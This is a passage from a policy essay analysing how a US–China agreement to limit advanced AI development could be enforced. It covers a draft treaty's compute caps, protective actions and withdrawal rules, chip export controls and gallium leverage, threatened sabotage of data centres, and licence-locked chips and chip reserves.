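The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose researchers believe that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union imposes extra obligations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could begin.

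Much like the snapback, this approval rule reverses the usual burden, so the developer cannot lawfully start if the two governments disagree. A technical body could also order a pause during training if monitors saw worrying behaviour.

By contrast, the draft's rules for punishment would let the United States and China each block action against itself. The two would at first be the only members of the executive council, which would have authority over the agreement and could act only by consensus. The council would decide whether a state had broken the agreement, and could then demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Brazil, for example, would have no vote and could be punished. The United States or China could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, or veto an order from the technical body to pause a run.

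The draft therefore relies on "protective actions" to restrain the two main parties. A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The state would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. The other parties would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as aggression.

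A nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise. Scher and colleagues reply that states would carry out such attacks anyway if they feared for their survival, and that it is safer to write down the limits. A written list of permitted targets might prevent some misunderstandings. But the draft is also open to abuse, because a government could attack a rival's most valuable industry and cite evidence that it could not reveal.

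Under the draft's withdrawal clause, a state could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip factories. If it left and then tried to build superhuman AI, it would still face protective actions. The parties could enforce this against a small country, but if the United States or China refused to surrender its chips, the others could only impose sanctions or attack.

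Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out. Each side could install a switch in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. The parties could also build chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences, or move important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. All of these measures act as deposits, so a state would lose far more by leaving the agreement. They would also create a new temptation, since a government could win the race by disabling its rival's chips when nobody had cheated.

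Their plan for reaching the full agreement, which they call one hypothetical path, begins with declarations and secure communications, then adds advance notice of large runs and tests of verification. Most of the binding limits take effect together in the fourth of six stages. By the logic of the staging example, the parties should divide that stage too, perhaps by moving a fixed share of each country's chips at a time.

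### Chip supply as leverage

The United States already has chips that China wants. Chinese developers prefer American designs, and many have rented American-designed chips in data centres outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

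In November 2026 the US government tightened its controls on both routes. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already exceeded this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

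Such a control reduces what China can do but gives China no reason to keep a promise. It becomes leverage only if the United States offers to relax it in return for compliance and threatens to restore it after a breach. If access to American computing were worth 1 a year to China, a conditional offer would let the agreement withstand a gain from cheating of up to 12 instead of 8, as in the tariff example.

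Renting chips to China suits a self-enforcing agreement better than selling them. A chip that has reached China can keep training models after a breach, but an American cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Washington could license a limited amount of rented computing each year as a benefit of the agreement. However, China might use the rented chips for harmless work and free its own for a forbidden project.

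Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the American debate over these controls. Anthropic and others argue that the United States can safely slow its AI development only if China slows down too, so strict controls could make restraint possible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies reply that strict controls push China towards self-sufficiency and waste the chance to keep it dependent. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Chinese analysts make a similar prediction but also think the controls could partly limit China's access to advanced computing power.

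Rhodium's estimates suggest that each side is partly right. American computing capacity would be 12 times China's in 2027 with strict enforcement and 6 times without it. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 if production grew quickly. American leverage could therefore fade within a few years, and an agreement that depended on it would need another way to deter cheating by then.

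China also has leverage because it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. Its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule violated understandings between Xi and Trump. The ministry also threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on gallium and other minerals, keeping its part of the trade truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai told The Straits Times that Beijing can still re-escalate if Washington goes further.

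Each country could therefore punish the other for a breach, which the Iran deal never allowed. The November dispute also shows a risk of linking issues. The American government presented the rule as closing a loophole, while China treated it as a breach of an understanding. If an AI agreement depended on chips and minerals, an ordinary trade dispute could end it even if neither side had broken the AI rules.

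### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, because their AI projects are easy to attack.

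Most punishments come after a state has cheated, but sabotage is meant to stop the cheating from succeeding. In the repeated game with a possible permanent lead, no agreement can last if a year of cheating has a 60 per cent chance of winning that lead. If sabotage would stop three in five attempts, the chance falls to 24 per cent, and any government with a δ of at least 0.66 will comply.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is to success. A laboratory could make its most important advance in software, without building anything visible from a satellite. Either side might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Supporters can reply that the largest training runs still need huge data centres, and that intelligence agencies can penetrate AI companies. But better training methods will allow developers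 to use smaller sites, which will weaken this reply.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A delay could still be enough if the other side used it to catch up or negotiate. But a developer that expected an attack would keep copies of its model and spread its work over several sites.

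The most serious danger is that sabotage could lead to war. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither had to act unless the other attacked. A state that relies on sabotage has to attack first, while its rival is still training its AI, and the rival may take the attack as the start of a larger war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to reduce this risk by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities. The United States and China have not agreed on what would count as a forbidden project.

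Sabotage may also end inspections. The bombing of Iran damaged the nuclear sites but ended inspections there, so outsiders know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the attack. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would probably end AI inspections in the same way and destroy the agreement. Sabotage could therefore back up an agreement only as a last resort.

### When punishment would come too late

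Later penalties would not deter a government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead. The other side would have to stop the run before it finished or be able to catch up quickly.

If each chip shut down unless both governments renewed its licence every 30 days, either government could stop a training run without an attack. The 32,000-chip run described earlier would take 90 days, so if inspectors became suspicious and one government refused to renew, the developer could complete at most a third of the run after the last renewal. Nobody has yet built such chips on a large scale, and older or undeclared chips would work without a licence. Each government would also give its rival the power to shut down computers that its hospitals and banks might rely on.

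Alternatively, each side can keep the ability to resume. Suppose a state begins a secret 90-day run and its rival discovers it on day 45. If the rival has chips, staff and data ready, it might begin a similar run five days later and finish 50 days after the cheater. If it needs another six months to reopen its data centres, it finishes about 230 days behind. A 50-day lead is much less likely to be decisive, though it might be if AI systems were improving themselves by then.

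A state that is able to resume AI development is also able to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement, which leaves AI chips in existence, might allow a country to break out quickly. If the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others far more time to respond. But dismantling would also give up most of the benefits of existing AI, and it would be dangerous if only one side complied. A government that had destroyed its own chips while its rival hid 100,000 could neither catch up nor retaliate in kind.

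Two distrustful states would be safer if they kept equal chip reserves, under inspection, until they were confident that they could find hidden chips. They could then reduce the reserves together in steps. The agreement would also have to specify when either side could use its reserve. For example, if a refused inspection released both governments from the cap after 24 hours, the victim would not have to prove a violation while the cheater continued its training run.
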